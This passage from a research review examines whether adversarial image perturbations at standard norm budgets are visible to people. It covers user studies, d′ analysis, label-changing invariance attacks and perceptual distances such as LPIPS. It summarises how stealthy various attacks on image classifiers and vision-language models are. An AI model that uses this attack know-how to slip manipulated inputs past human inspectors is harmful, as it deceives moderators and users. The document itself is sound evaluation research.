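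ℓ2 predicts ratings this well, even though its thresholds varied so much for Sen and colleagues, because the two experiments tested it differently. The database runs from invisible changes to wrecked pictures, with gradient sign budgets from 0.002 to 0.4, a factor of 200. Almost any measure that grows with the strength of the attack will put such images in roughly the right order. All six attacks also follow the network's gradients, so the database contains nothing like a solid square or a patch of altered pixels around the eyes. A norm can correctly order stronger and weaker versions of similar noise and still fail to predict which of two quite different changes people will notice first.

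MAD's first place has a similar weakness. *Evaluating quality metrics through the lenses of psychophysical measurements of low-level vision* (Hammou, Cai and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 quality measures against what vision scientists know about how people see simple patterns. On a score for predicting when people first detect a pattern on a plain background, MAD got 0.125, PSNR 0.428 and the best measure, ColorVideoVDP, 0.89. MAD may grade visible damage well but be poor at predicting when damage becomes visible, which is what matters for setting a budget.

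Hammou and colleagues also explain why equal pixel errors are not equally visible. People are most sensitive to patterns that repeat two to four times per degree of the visual field, and less sensitive to coarser or finer ones. PSNR responds equally to all of them, while SSIM overweights fine detail. Texture in the picture also hides a pattern laid over it (masking). SSIM showed little of this effect in their tests, even though its formula makes some allowance for textured regions.

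### Laboratory tests and newer comparisons

Sen and colleagues used only three photographs, a limit they acknowledge, and participants viewed them on their own desktops, laptops and tablets. The displays probably shifted the thresholds, but they are unlikely to explain the differences between the changes, because each person saw all ten changes to each photograph.

Participants could also look back at the original whenever they liked, which real viewers often can't do. Without the original, thresholds would presumably rise more for some changes than for others. A slight fading of the whole picture would be very hard to spot, but a square with sharp edges might still look wrong. The mismatch could well be larger in practice.

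A more awkward problem is that participants decided for themselves what counted as noticing. Some may have submitted a picture on a hunch, which the attention checks would not catch. A forced choice between two images avoids this because people must pick the altered one, and guessing would be right 50% of the time.

Berardino, Ballé and colleagues (2017), in *Eigen-Distortions of Hierarchical Representations*, had already used that method to compare changes by ℓ2 length. For a model that turns an image into a list of responses, they computed the directions in which a change of fixed length alters the responses most and least, which are the top and bottom singular vectors of the model's Jacobian. If the toy Jacobian with singular values 6.71 and 2.24 described human vision, people would notice a change in the second direction only once it was three times as long as a just-noticeable change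 in the first.

Berardino and colleagues showed observers a photograph and an altered copy for a second each and asked which was more distorted. The threshold was the ℓ2 length of the alteration at which observers were right 75% of the time. The study used six photographs, with 10 observers for one set of models and 19 for another. Thresholds differed between the predicted directions, whereas they would be the same in every direction if the ℓ2 norm correctly measured how noticeable a change is. The gap was widest for simple models of early vision that adjust to local brightness and contrast.

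Nobody seems to have repeated Sen and colleagues' experiment exactly, but Kamao, Ono and colleagues (2025), in *MAME*, ran a laboratory test using similar logic. Eight people sat 70 cm from a screen with their heads fixed while an eye tracker checked where they looked. In each trial, they saw an original and an altered image, then said which of the two a third image matched. The program adjusted each change until people were right about 71% of the time.

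The changes followed features from an early, a middle and a late layer of a neural network. At the detection threshold, all the changes should be equally hard for people to see, yet the contrast of the difference image, which is close to an ℓ2 norm per pixel, varied strongly with the layer and was highest for the early one. SSIM and the learned distance LPIPS varied too. The images appeared 4 to 12 degrees from where people were looking, so the thresholds describe peripheral vision and may not apply to a picture someone looks at directly.

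Two recent surveys compared real attacks under a shared ℓ∞ budget. Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025), in *How stealthy is stealthy?*, showed 127 people cat pictures that four attacks had altered by at most 0.05, or about 13 levels. The table gives the share of responses that called the picture unaltered or the change only slightly visible.

| Attack | How it changes the picture | Unaltered or slightly visible (%) |
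|---|---|---|
| SimBA-DCT | mostly coarse wave patterns | 82.3 |
| ECLIPSE | blurred gradients | 62.6 |
| SimBA | individual pixel values | 27.2 |
| Square Attack | large squares | 8.9 |

The spread is very large for a single budget. Some of it may reflect how much of the budget each attack used, since perturbations under the same ℓ∞ cap can have very different ℓ2 norms, which Panebianco and colleagues don't report. People who had never heard of adversarial examples were more suspicious of all the pictures, including the unaltered ones, but they ranked the attacks in the same order as people who had.

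*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) compared four attacks on models that handle both images and text, all with a budget of 16 levels. Ten participants each saw 40 images, all adversarial, but were told that exactly half were perturbed and asked to choose those 20. They chose 84% of the images from one attack, 54% from another and about 30% from each of the other two. Because everyone had to choose half the images, these figures rank the attacks but don't show how often people would spot any of them unprompted.

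## At what budgets do people spot adversarial images?

A detection rate, the share of altered images that people flag, means little without a false-alarm rate, the share of untouched images that the same people flag. A viewer who flags every image will catch 100% of the adversarial ones without seeing anything wrong with them. A low detection rate can also come from viewers who rarely flag any image, even when the changes are obvious.

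### Sensitivity and suspicion

Psychologists combine the two rates into the sensitivity index, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime". They assume that each image looks suspicious to the viewer to some degree, and that the viewer flags every image above a personal cutoff. Clean images vary in how suspicious they look, because some genuine photographs are grainy or oddly lit, and psychologists model this variation as a bell curve. They model altered images with a bell curve of the same width, shifted upwards by d′ standard deviations.

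Let H be the detection rate and F the false-alarm rate. The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.50) = 0, z(0.84) ≈ 1 and z(0.02) ≈ −2.05. If the cutoff lies k standard deviations above the average clean image, then z(F) = −k and z(H) = d′ − k. Subtracting one from the other gives

d′ = z(H) − z(F).

A more suspicious viewer has a lower cutoff k, which raises both H and F, but k cancels out of the difference. At d′ = 0 the viewer cannot tell altered images from clean ones. With a cutoff halfway between the two curves, a viewer judges 69% of images correctly at d′ = 1 and 84% at d′ = 2.

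*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* reports both rates for one of its attacks, averaged over ten groups of users. People saw 25 altered and 25 clean images in random order and labelled each one "perturbed" or "clean".

| ℓ∞ budget | Altered images flagged | Clean images flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 27.4% | 6.9% | −0.60 + 1.48 = 0.88 |
| 16/255 | 42% | 2% | −0.20 + 2.05 = 1.85 |

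The paper emphasizes that viewers missed 58% of the altered images at 16/255, even though they knew to look for perturbations. But these viewers were reluctant to flag any image. With a cutoff halfway between the curves for clean and altered images, viewers with the same sensitivity would have caught about 82% of the altered images and wrongly flagged 18% of the clean ones. At 8/255, they would have caught about 67% and wrongly flagged 33%.

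The detection rates alone also understate how much the budget matters, because people flagged more clean images in the 8/255 test. If they had flagged 6.9% of clean images in both tests, the model predicts they would have flagged 64% of the altered images at 16/255, compared with 27% at 8/255.

A false-alarm rate of 2% is half an image in 25, so the d′ of 1.85 is rough. Moving each false-alarm rate up or down by its reported standard deviation gives a d′ between 0.73 and 1.08 at 8/255 and between 1.60 and 2.45 at 16/255. These ranges don't overlap, so the difference in d′ between the two budgets is probably real.

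### Birds and faces

Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, ran a much larger survey. They recruited 330 paid participants through Prolific and showed each of them 50 pictures of birds at 224 × 224 pixels. The pictures were ten photographs, each shown in a clean version and in four versions altered with ℓ∞ budgets of 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. Participants said whether each picture had been perturbed.

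Participants almost always missed the smallest changes, but they flagged most images at 4/255 and over 80% at 8/255. Redgrave and Czajka concluded that a budget of 8/255 may produce images too easily noticed to count as truly successful attacks.

The paper plots the false-alarm rate but does not give the number in the text. The rate was probably low, because people rarely flagged images at 1/255 and had little reason to flag clean images more often than these nearly identical ones. Even if people had flagged 20% of the clean images, a detection rate of 80% would give a d′ of about 1.7, nearly twice the 0.88 in the table for the same budget.

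The survey's design probably made the task easier. Participants began with labelled examples at 8/255 and 1/255, so they knew what the perturbations looked like. Each bird also appeared five times, which let people compare a noisy version with their memory of a cleaner one. Because four out of five images were altered, people who expected many altered images did well. That expectation would mainly lower their cutoff for calling an image altered, and so raise both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, but the examples and repeats could have raised d′ itself.

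Xu, Kamath and colleagues (2025), in *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization*, tested perturbations meant to stop image generators from learning a person's face. Twenty-six volunteers saw each altered portrait beside its original and said which was perturbed, or that both were the same. Each budget had 30 pairs, for 780 answers. The volunteers answered correctly 35% of the time at 4/255, 60.8% at 8/255 and 88.3% at 16/255.

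Xu and colleagues describe the 35% as statistically identical to chance, since there were three possible answers. But no pair was identical, so "both are the same" was always wrong. A person who saw no difference and said so would score 0%, while one who always guessed between the first and second image would score about 50%. Chance is one in three only if people who see no difference choose evenly among the three answers.

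If people guess when they see no difference, they actually saw one in about 3% of pairs at 4/255, 41% at 8/255 and 82% at 16/255. If they always answer "the same" instead, every correct answer is a real detection, and the shares are 35%, 61% and 88%. The two estimates are close at 16/255 but far apart at 4/255. Counting how often people picked the wrong image would help decide between them, because people who are guessing pick the wrong image as often as the right one. Xu and colleagues report only the overall error rate, so their result at 4/255 is compatible with invisibility but does not establish it.

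| Study | Pictures | Viewers | Task | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redgrave and Czajka | birds | 330 people | judge one image, four in five altered | most flagged | over 80% flagged | not tested |
| Xu and colleagues | faces | 26 people | find the altered image beside its original | 35% correct | 60.8% correct | 88.3% correct |
| *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* | mixed photographs | ten groups | judge one image, half altered | not tested | 27.4% flagged | 42% flagged |

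At 8/255, people flagged roughly three times as many images in the first study as in the third. The detection rate at a given budget depends on the attack, the photographs and the question people answer.

### Four attacks at 16/255

In the test where ten participants chose the 20 most suspicious of 40 altered images, all four attacks had an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255. The next table gives the share of images people chose and the perturbation size for each attack. The paper's ℓ2 figures are evidently averages per value on the 0-to-1 scale, and the table converts them to levels out of 255.

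| Attack | Root-mean-square change, in levels | Chosen as perturbed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AnyAttack | 14.5 | 84 |
| SSA-CWA | 15.3 | 54 |
| M-Attack-V2 | 11.2 | 32 |
| M-Attack | 9.2 | 30 |

The size of the changes explains part of the difference in how often people chose each attack's images. AnyAttack and SSA-CWA used nearly the whole budget at every value, and people chose their images more often. But people chose SSA-CWA's images much less often than AnyAttack's, although SSA-CWA made slightly larger changes. People chose M-Attack-V2's and M-Attack's images almost equally often, although M-Attack-V2's changes were about a fifth larger. The pattern of the change evidently matters too, but ten participants are too few to measure its effect precisely.

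In Panebianco and colleagues' survey of cat pictures, more than half of the participants called the pictures from two of the four attacks "very much visible".

### How SCOOTER tests raters

None of the three studies in the comparison table describes checking that participants were paying attention. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) presents a standard procedure that includes such checks. The procedure was designed for unrestricted attacks, which have no pixel-norm budget and may, for example, recolour a wall or redraw part of a scene. The results therefore don't give the ε at which people start to notice changes, but the same procedure would work for images altered within a norm budget.

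They recruit adults on Prolific who report fluent English and normal colour vision, and pay them about £9 an hour. Participants use a desktop or laptop computer with the screen at full brightness. A session goes as follows:

1. Participants identify digits in five colour-vision plates and leave the study if they get one wrong.
2. They read about common kinds of editing, such as odd colours and added noise, and then pick out the edited image in six pairs. They need at least five correct answers to continue.
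3. They rate 106 images, one at a time, from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). Fifty are real, 50 come from a single attack and six are attention checks.

Three of the attention checks are badly corrupted photographs, and the other three contain written instructions to choose a particular answer. Fazlija and colleagues discard the ratings of anyone who fails two or more. In their first experiment they invited 128 people, of whom 17 failed the colour test, 16 failed the comprehension test and five failed the attention checks. Only 74 produced usable ratings.

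The researchers made the practice pairs by hand in a photo editor so that participants would not learn what any particular attack looks like. The software picks the 100 images at random for each participant, so most of the altered photographs a participant sees appear without their originals.

Fazlija and colleagues start by assuming that real and altered images receive different ratings, and call an attack imperceptible only if the data show that the two averages lie within 0.2 points of each other. An ordinary test checks whether the ratings differ. A small or careless study can easily find no significant difference, and researchers may then declare the attack imperceptible.

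They chose the margin of 0.2 by drawing millions of random subsets of 50 participants and measuring how much the average rating of real images varied. The largest range was from 0.75 to 1.11, around an average of 0.92. The margin therefore reflects how much ratings vary by chance, and is weak evidence of how large a difference would matter to a viewer.

The choice of margin made no difference to the verdicts. In six experiments with 346 participants in total, all six attacks failed.

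| Attack | Type | Real images | Altered images | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | diffusion | 0.59 | −0.52 | 1.11 |
| ACA | diffusion | 0.72 | −1.16 | 1.87 |
| SemanticAdv | colour | 0.92 | −1.06 | 1.98 |
| DiffAttack | diffusion | 1.00 | −1.39 | 2.39 |
| cAdv | colour | 0.92 | −1.67 | 2.59 |
| Natural Color Fool | colour | 1.03 | −1.69 | 2.72 |

Even the smallest gap is more than five times the permitted margin, although earlier papers had presented such attacks as imperceptible. However, Fazlija and colleagues attacked a network trained to resist ℓ∞ perturbations of 4/255, so the attacks may have needed more conspicuous changes than they would against an ordinary network.

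People also rated real images differently depending on the altered images shown with them. They rated real images at 1.03 when the altered ones had garish colours, but at only 0.59 when the altered ones came from AdvPP, the subtlest attack. They spent about eight seconds on each image in the AdvPP experiment, compared with about six in most of the others. In the vision-language study, people also flagged more clean images when the budget fell from 16/255 to 8/255. When altered images are hard to recognize, people start to suspect the real ones, which is another reason to measure false alarms separately in every test.

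### With the original, without it and without a warning

Other things being equal, people should notice smaller changes to a photograph when they can see the original beside it. Both pictures contain the same natural grain, so any difference between them is evidence of tampering. A viewer who sees only the altered photograph has to decide whether its grain came from an attacker, a cheap camera or file compression.

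According to Fazlija and colleagues, ACA, one of the attacks in *SCOOTER*, produces new images that only vaguely resemble their originals. Anyone who saw the two side by side would notice the difference at once, yet people who saw ACA's images alone rated them as less suspicious than images whose colours cAdv had changed.

The benefit of seeing the original image does not show up across the three norm-bounded studies. People who saw single pictures of birds at 8/255 detected more perturbations than people who saw faces beside their originals. The studies used different attacks and gave different amounts of practice, and these differences could easily outweigh the benefit.

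How often people flag an adversarial image also depends on the other images in the test. In the vision-language study, people flagged 42% of the M-Attack-V2 images at 16/255 when half of the set was clean, but only 32% when they had to pick half of a set that also contained the more conspicuous AnyAttack images.

None of these studies tested casual viewers, who have no reason to look for perturbations. *Transferable Attack against Face Swapping in an Extended Space* (2026) came closer in one respect by showing each face for only two seconds, but it then asked people to score the artifacts, so they knew what to look for. The survey by Panebianco and colleagues asked participants whether they knew the term "adversarial example" before showing them any pictures, which could have made them more alert.

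The d′ model gives a rough idea of how a lack of suspicion affects whether people spot adversarial images. The table uses the sensitivities from the vision-language study and changes only the cutoff.

| Clean images flagged | Altered images flagged at 8/255 | Altered images flagged at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 52% | 84% |
| 6.9% | 27% | 64% |
| 2% | 12% | 42% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 11% |

The bottom row might describe someone scrolling through photographs who stops only for the strangest one in a thousand. Even with no loss of sensitivity, that person would miss nearly nine in ten altered images at 16/255. Real casual viewers would probably miss more, because they also spend less time on each picture and often see it at a smaller size.

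A professional inspector, such as a moderator who checks uploaded photographs, usually has no original for comparison. Judging single images in a set that includes clean ones is therefore the closest match of the three. It still overstates how well an inspector would do, because half or more of the images in these experiments were altered. If one upload in a thousand is adversarial, an inspector who performs as people did at 16/255 would raise about 48 false alarms for every attack caught. An inspector who had to investigate each alarm would soon become less suspicious and miss more attacks.

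The side-by-side test suits people who have the original image, such as someone who adds a protective perturbation to their own portrait and wants to know whether it spoils the picture. Friends who see only the published version cannot compare it with the original, like viewers in a single-image test.

### Can 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255 be called imperceptible?

People who are looking for adversarial changes can usually spot them at a budget of 16/255. They found the altered face in 88% of pairs, and they could distinguish altered photographs from clean ones fairly well even without the original. Many images at this budget would get past an unsuspecting viewer, but that doesn't make the changes imperceptible, because unsuspecting viewers also miss plenty of visible things.

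Attentive viewers can also spot some perturbations at a budget of 8/255. The low detection rate in the vision-language study shows that one attack can be hard to spot at this budget on ordinary photographs, but the survey of bird pictures shows that other attacks can be easy to spot. Researchers who use 8/255 therefore need to test their own attack with viewers before calling the result invisible.

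The evidence on 4/255 is mixed. Volunteers had trouble finding the change in faces, even with the original beside the altered image, while people with some practice flagged most of the altered bird images. In the earlier just-noticeable difference experiment, a typical participant noticed one attack on a panda photograph at about this size. A budget of 4/255 can reasonably be called hard to notice for some attacks and untrained viewers, but not imperceptible in general. Of the budgets in these studies, 1/255 comes closest to being imperceptible, since people who had seen examples still almost always missed the change.

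All of these results come from photographs much larger than CIFAR-10 images. The same noise is probably easier to see on a small image that has been enlarged, so these detection rates don't justify calling 8/255 imperceptible on CIFAR-10.

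## Can a small-norm change alter what people recognise?

A robust accuracy benchmark compares the model's answer with the label of the original image. This comparison is valid as long as people would still give the altered image that label, even if they can see the change. If a change within the budget makes a picture of a bird look like a frog to people, the benchmark still counts "bird" as the correct answer.

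### One pixel and one small rotation

Kumar, who proposed the singular-value detector, gives an example of a 6 that becomes a 5 when a single pixel changes. The two digits differ mainly in whether the lower loop is closed, so one pixel at the join can turn one into the other. Kumar puts the difference below 1% "in the L2 sense", which probably refers to squared length. Turning one black pixel white is a 1% change in squared length if the image is as bright as 100 white pixels, whereas a 1% change in length would require 10,000. This is a single chosen example with no test on viewers, but it is enough to refute the idea that a change with a small ℓ2 norm always preserves meaning.

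Ordinary digits from different classes can also be close together in ℓ2. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, shows an MNIST 7 and 9 that are only 3.21 apart. Changing every pixel of the 7 by 0.3 has a larger ℓ2 norm, 8.4, but would usually leave a readable 7. Goodfellow used such pairs to argue that ℓ∞ preserves labels better than ℓ0, ℓ1 or ℓ2, since the 7 and the 9 are 0.996 apart in ℓ∞, well above 0.3.

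Shifting an image can easily produce the opposite failure, a large-norm change that doesn't alter what people recognise. Suppose a 32 × 32 colour image consists of black and white vertical stripes, each one pixel wide. Shifting it sideways by one pixel swaps black and white everywhere. People would still see the same stripes, but the change has an ℓ2 norm of 55.4, the largest possible for a colour image of that size.

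Real photographs change less, but the distances are still large. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, measured the changes in two CIFAR-sized pictures, one of a dog and one of a horse, that another team had slightly rotated and shifted. A network classified the dog as a cat and the horse as a truck, though people would still recognise both animals. At least 98% of the values had changed. The ℓ2 distance was at least 15.83 and the ℓ∞ distance at least 0.87, both about 30 times the corresponding RobustBench budgets for CIFAR-10.

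Borji (2022), in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, proposes dropping the norm and defining an adversarial example as any altered input that keeps its true label but makes the model wrong. This definition includes rotations and excludes Kumar's digit, but it requires someone to establish the true label of every altered image.

### Sharif, Bauer and Reiter's study

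Sharif and colleagues tested whether people still give an image the same label after a small-norm change. They recruited 399 people in the United States through Prolific and ran a separate study for each of three norms. Each participant labelled 25 images, choosing from ten labels. One group saw the originals, another saw images from attacks meant to fool only a network, and a third saw images at a similar distance from the originals but designed to mislead people too. Participants never saw two versions of the same image, so they couldn't use the original as a guide.

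For ℓ0, a member of the team edited 75 MNIST digits by hand, changing as few pixels as possible. For ℓ2 and ℓ∞, the researchers attacked 100 CIFAR-10 images with gradient methods, using SSIM to steer one set of attacks towards images that resembled the originals and the other towards images that resembled them less. The table gives the percentage of answers that matched the original label.

| Images | Size of the change | Originals | Attack on the network only | Attack on people too |
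|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ℓ0, about 5% of pixels | 95 | 97 | 3 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 distance of 6 | 93 | 89 | 57 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ distance of 0.1 | 91 | 79 | 36 |

The hand-edited digits differed from their originals in about 35 pixels on average and evidently looked like other digits. Participants rated their confidence in those answers at 4.19 out of 5, compared with 4.47 for the originals. Confidence fell to about 3 on the CIFAR-10 images meant to mislead people. Many of those images had probably become hard to recognize without looking clearly like anything else.

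The budgets for photographs were also large. An ℓ∞ distance of 0.1 is 25.5 levels, more than three times the usual 8, and an ℓ2 distance of 6 is 12 times the RobustBench budget. Sharif and colleagues concede that it may be impossible to fool people at lower thresholds, but add that lower thresholds could also stop attacks from fooling networks.

### Changing the digit while the model keeps its answer

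An attacker can exploit these label changes by altering what people see while keeping the model's answer the same. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) found a way to change the class-specific content of almost any MNIST or ImageNet image without changing a network's hidden activations. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) then looked for such changes inside the norm balls that defences use. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) extended this work.

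Let f(x) be the model's answer and O(x) the label people give. Starting from an image that the model classifies correctly, an invariance adversarial example x* satisfies

f(x*) = f(x), O(x*) ≠ O(x) and ‖x* − x‖ ≤ ε.

People must also see a definite new class in x*, so an unrecognizable smear does not count. A classifier that answers "3" to everything is perfectly robust on every 3, because no perturbation can change its answer, but it also still answers "3" when a change turns a 3 into a 5.

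The attack on MNIST never consults the model:

1. Take a test digit, such as an 8.
2. Search the training digits of other classes, allowing small rotations and shifts, for the one closest to it. This might be a 3.
3. Change the 8 to look more like the 3 without exceeding the budget.

Tramèr and colleagues made 100 such images for each budget, and one of them also edited 50 test digits by hand. Forty people labelled these images, mixed with unaltered digits. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of the participants agreed on a new label.

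| Budget | Automatic attack, success (%) | Hand-made images, success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0, about 26 pixels on average | 55 | not given |
| ℓ∞, 0.3 | 21 | 26 |
| ℓ∞, 0.4 | 37 | 88 |

A perturbation within the MNIST budget of 0.3 can change which digit people see, even though the closest training digits from different classes are 0.737 apart in ℓ∞. The distance between existing digits doesn't rule this out, because an attacker can create digits that are not in the dataset.

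On the successful images at a budget of 0.3, an undefended network matched people's new label 33% of the time, and a network trained with PGD at that budget never did. These percentages are rough because they appear to come from only 21 images. At 0.4, with more images, the undefended network matched the new label 51% of the time, while Binary-ABS, a defence with a reported robust accuracy of 60% at that budget, matched it only 8% of the time.

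A certificate doesn't prevent this failure, because even a correct proof can guarantee the original label for images that people now read as different digits. One network was proven to keep the correct original label for at least 87% of test digits under any ℓ∞ change of up to 0.4. On the 100 automatic images at 0.4, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time, exactly the share of images on which the attack had failed to change people's label. On the hand-made images, agreement was 12%, again equal to the share of failed attacks.

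### Why training for a wide norm ball can backfire

For each image x, let ε*(x) be the norm of the smallest change that makes people see another class. If a model gives the same answer throughout a ball of radius ε > ε*(x), it must be wrong somewhere inside that ball. If ε is smaller than ε*(x), training within the ball does not prevent mistakes on images outside it that people still label as before, such as a slightly rotated copy. The best radius also varies by image. It is less than one pixel's change for Kumar's 6 but might be much larger for a boldly drawn 0.

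Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing a distance that avoids this conflict is as hard as solving the classification task itself. If a distance always placed images with the same label closer together than images with different labels, one labelled example of each class would be enough to classify any image by finding the nearest example.

Jacobsen and colleagues connect the problem to singular values. A small spectral norm keeps a linear classifier stable, but changing an input along a direction with a singular value of zero has no effect on the classifier's scores, even if the change is meaningful to people.

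It may seem strange that a model could ignore meaningful changes and still score well on test images. Tramèr and colleagues explain this with a small mathematical example, which works as follows in simplified form. An input has a feature x₁, equal to 0.5 or −0.5, whose sign is the true label. It also has a feature x₂, equal to 1 or −1, which agrees with the label with probability

(1 + 1/k)/2.

In the wider world k might be 100, so x₂ agrees with the true label 50.5% of the time and is nearly useless for predicting it. In a tidied dataset with k = 1.1, it agrees 95.5% of the time, so a classifier that uses only x₂ has about that accuracy, and no ℓ∞ perturbation below 1 can change its predictions. But lowering x₁ from 0.5 to −0.1 changes the true label without changing the classifier's prediction.

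MNIST digits are similarly tidy because they are centred and straightened. For example, the number of bright pixels predicts fairly well whether a digit is an 8, even under ℓ∞ noise of 0.4, but it would presumably predict poorly for handwriting in general.

In their experiments, networks trained with PGD at larger budgets matched people's labels for the altered digits less often. Even networks trained at budgets below 0.1 did worse on this test than an undefended network. Adding small rotations and shifts to the training attack helped, but networks trained for large budgets still did worse than the undefended one.

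The evidence comes from MNIST because no other image dataset then had models robust to large perturbations. Tramèr and colleagues also show an ImageNet photograph in which a pineapple replaces a goldfinch, at an ℓ2 distance of 19 from the original. Random noise with the same ℓ2 norm leaves the goldfinch recognisable. Any dataset with small objects has this problem, because covering a small object changes few pixels.

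### What people see at standard budgets

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a CIFAR-10 network and attacked it with AutoAttack at the usual perturbation budget of 8/255. Its accuracy on the 10,000 attacked test images was 73.71%, a record at the time. Three members of the team and GPT-4 then labelled the 2,629 attacked images it misclassified.

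The paper's overall figures imply that the three people labelled about 64% of these images correctly. They were about 25 points more accurate on the unattacked versions. The paper counted an image as valid if at least two of the four raters chose the original label, or one person chose it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of those, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class, so the attack had apparently produced a convincing image of a different object. The rest showed no clear object.

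Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that people would correctly label 90.46% of the whole attacked test set. This assumes that they would correctly label all 7,371 images that the network got right, which nobody checked. The raters also knew the project, and some of the invalid images may have been hard to recognize before the attack. On the other hand, the attack was designed to fool the network, and one designed to fool people might have fooled them more often.

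In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) used robust networks to change what people see in larger photographs. They ran PGD against several versions of ResNet-50 on 224 × 224 images. They then recruited 119 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, showed them images for a fifth of a second each, and asked them to choose one of nine animal categories.

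The most effective network had been trained at an ℓ2 budget of 3. When attacks on it used a budget of 30, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original category. When the attack targeted a particular animal, people chose that animal about 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Changes made with an ordinary network had little effect on people at the same budget, and blending in a picture of the target animal didn't work either. Showing the images for up to 0.8 seconds made little difference, so short display times don't explain the result.

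An ℓ2 norm of 30 is small compared with the typical distance of 130 between ImageNet photographs, and random noise with that norm doesn't stop people from recognising the object. But it corresponds to a root-mean-square change of about 20 levels on the 0–255 scale, and is nearly five times the largest ℓ2 norm possible under RobustBench's ImageNet ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. Gaziv and colleagues asked people what they saw, not whether the picture looked altered, so their result doesn't establish whether the changes were visible.

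Later evidence supports the same conclusion, but more weakly. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) reports that a lecture audience agreed with an attack's target label on images altered by at most 8/255. The audience chose from a limited set of classes, which could have pushed them towards the target. McNeal and Ratan Murty found that changes made with robust networks looked meaningful and transferred between models of brain activity, but they did not test which objects people recognised. Robust training does not by itself make a model categorise as people do, as the title of *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) states.

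### Images that only the model can read

In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (July 2026) measured how far a model's answers can diverge from people's when the perturbation is large. The attack reverses both parts of PGD. Each step lowers the loss, so the model keeps its correct answer, and the projection pushes the image outwards until its ℓ2 distance from the original is at least a chosen minimum. The attack nearly always succeeded, and a CIFAR-10 network still classified all the images in the table correctly with almost complete confidence.

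| Minimum ℓ2 distance | 0 | 1 | 2.5 | 5 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People correct, attacked images (%) | 85 | 88 | 88 | 63 | 37 | 9 | 8 |
| People correct, random noise of equal length (%) | 85 | 73 | 81 | 50 | 44 | 8 | 5 |

Only five people took part, and each figure for attacked images comes from 12 to 23 answers. The fall from 88% to 8% is too large to be due to chance, but the differences between the two rows are not reliable.

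At a distance of 16, people answered "cannot tell" 83% of the time. Most of these images therefore fall outside the definition used by Tramèr and colleagues, which requires a definite new class. A good model would also abstain on them. The attack worked equally well on an undefended network and an adversarially trained one, so training for robustness within a norm ball can't be the only cause of insensitivity.

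### Are label changes rare at small budgets?

A defender of norm budgets can reply that most of these failures need large perturbations. The table compares the rates, but they come from different tasks, so they don't form a single curve.

| Images | Budget | Target of the attack | Effect on people |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | robust network | 7.3% of test images became invalid |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 25.5/255 | network and people | wrong answers rose from 9% to 64% |
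| MNIST | ℓ∞, 76.5/255 | people | 21% to 26% of digits changed label |
| MNIST | ℓ∞, 102/255 | people | 37% to 88% of digits changed label |
| Restricted ImageNet | ℓ2, 30 | robust network | about 90% of answers changed |

The reply is partly right. At 8/255, more than nine in ten CIFAR-10 images kept a recognizable original label, and only about 2.8% of the test set turned into convincing pictures of something else. In Borji's pilot, people did no worse at ℓ2 distances of 1 and 2.5 than on clean images, and both distances are above RobustBench's ℓ2 budget of 0.5. The pilot is weak reassurance, though, because its attack was not designed to mislead people and it collected few answers.

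But the 727 invalid images, 7.3% of the test set, made up 28% of the record network's errors, and that network had beaten the previous record by only about three percentage points. A few hundred bad labels can decide the ranking near the top of a leaderboard, though they hardly matter for a weak model that fails on half the test set.

Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing invalid images from the benchmark, which raises their network's score from 73.71% to 79.49%. But AutoAttack creates a new perturbation for each network, so an image that stays recognizable when the attack targets one network may look like a different animal when it targets another. People would have to check the images again for every new model.

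## Do perceptual distances make better budgets?

People can't judge every step of an attack, so a budget has to be a formula. The main alternative to a norm is a perceptual distance, a formula meant to predict how different two images look. Structural similarity is an early example, but the value at which viewers noticed a change wasn't constant. Newer distances compare a neural network's internal activations on the two images.

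### How LPIPS works

The best-known of these is LPIPS, short for Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity, which Richard Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2018. It uses a network trained to classify photographs, such as AlexNet. Each layer of the network produces a grid of positions, and each position holds a list of activations, numbers that record how strongly various patterns are present there. The calculation has four steps:

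1. Run both images through the network and record the activations at several layers.
2. Divide the list at each position by its own length, so that it has length 1.
3. Subtract one image's lists from the other's and square the differences.
4. Average over the positions in each layer and add up the layers.

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, take the square root of the result and write it as

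d(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂,

where φ(x) is the long list of all the rescaled activations. LPIPS is therefore still an ℓ2 distance, but between activations instead of pixels. The original version also gives each kind of activation a weight, fitted to people's judgements of which of two distorted images is closer to a reference. Laidlaw and colleagues leave the weights out.

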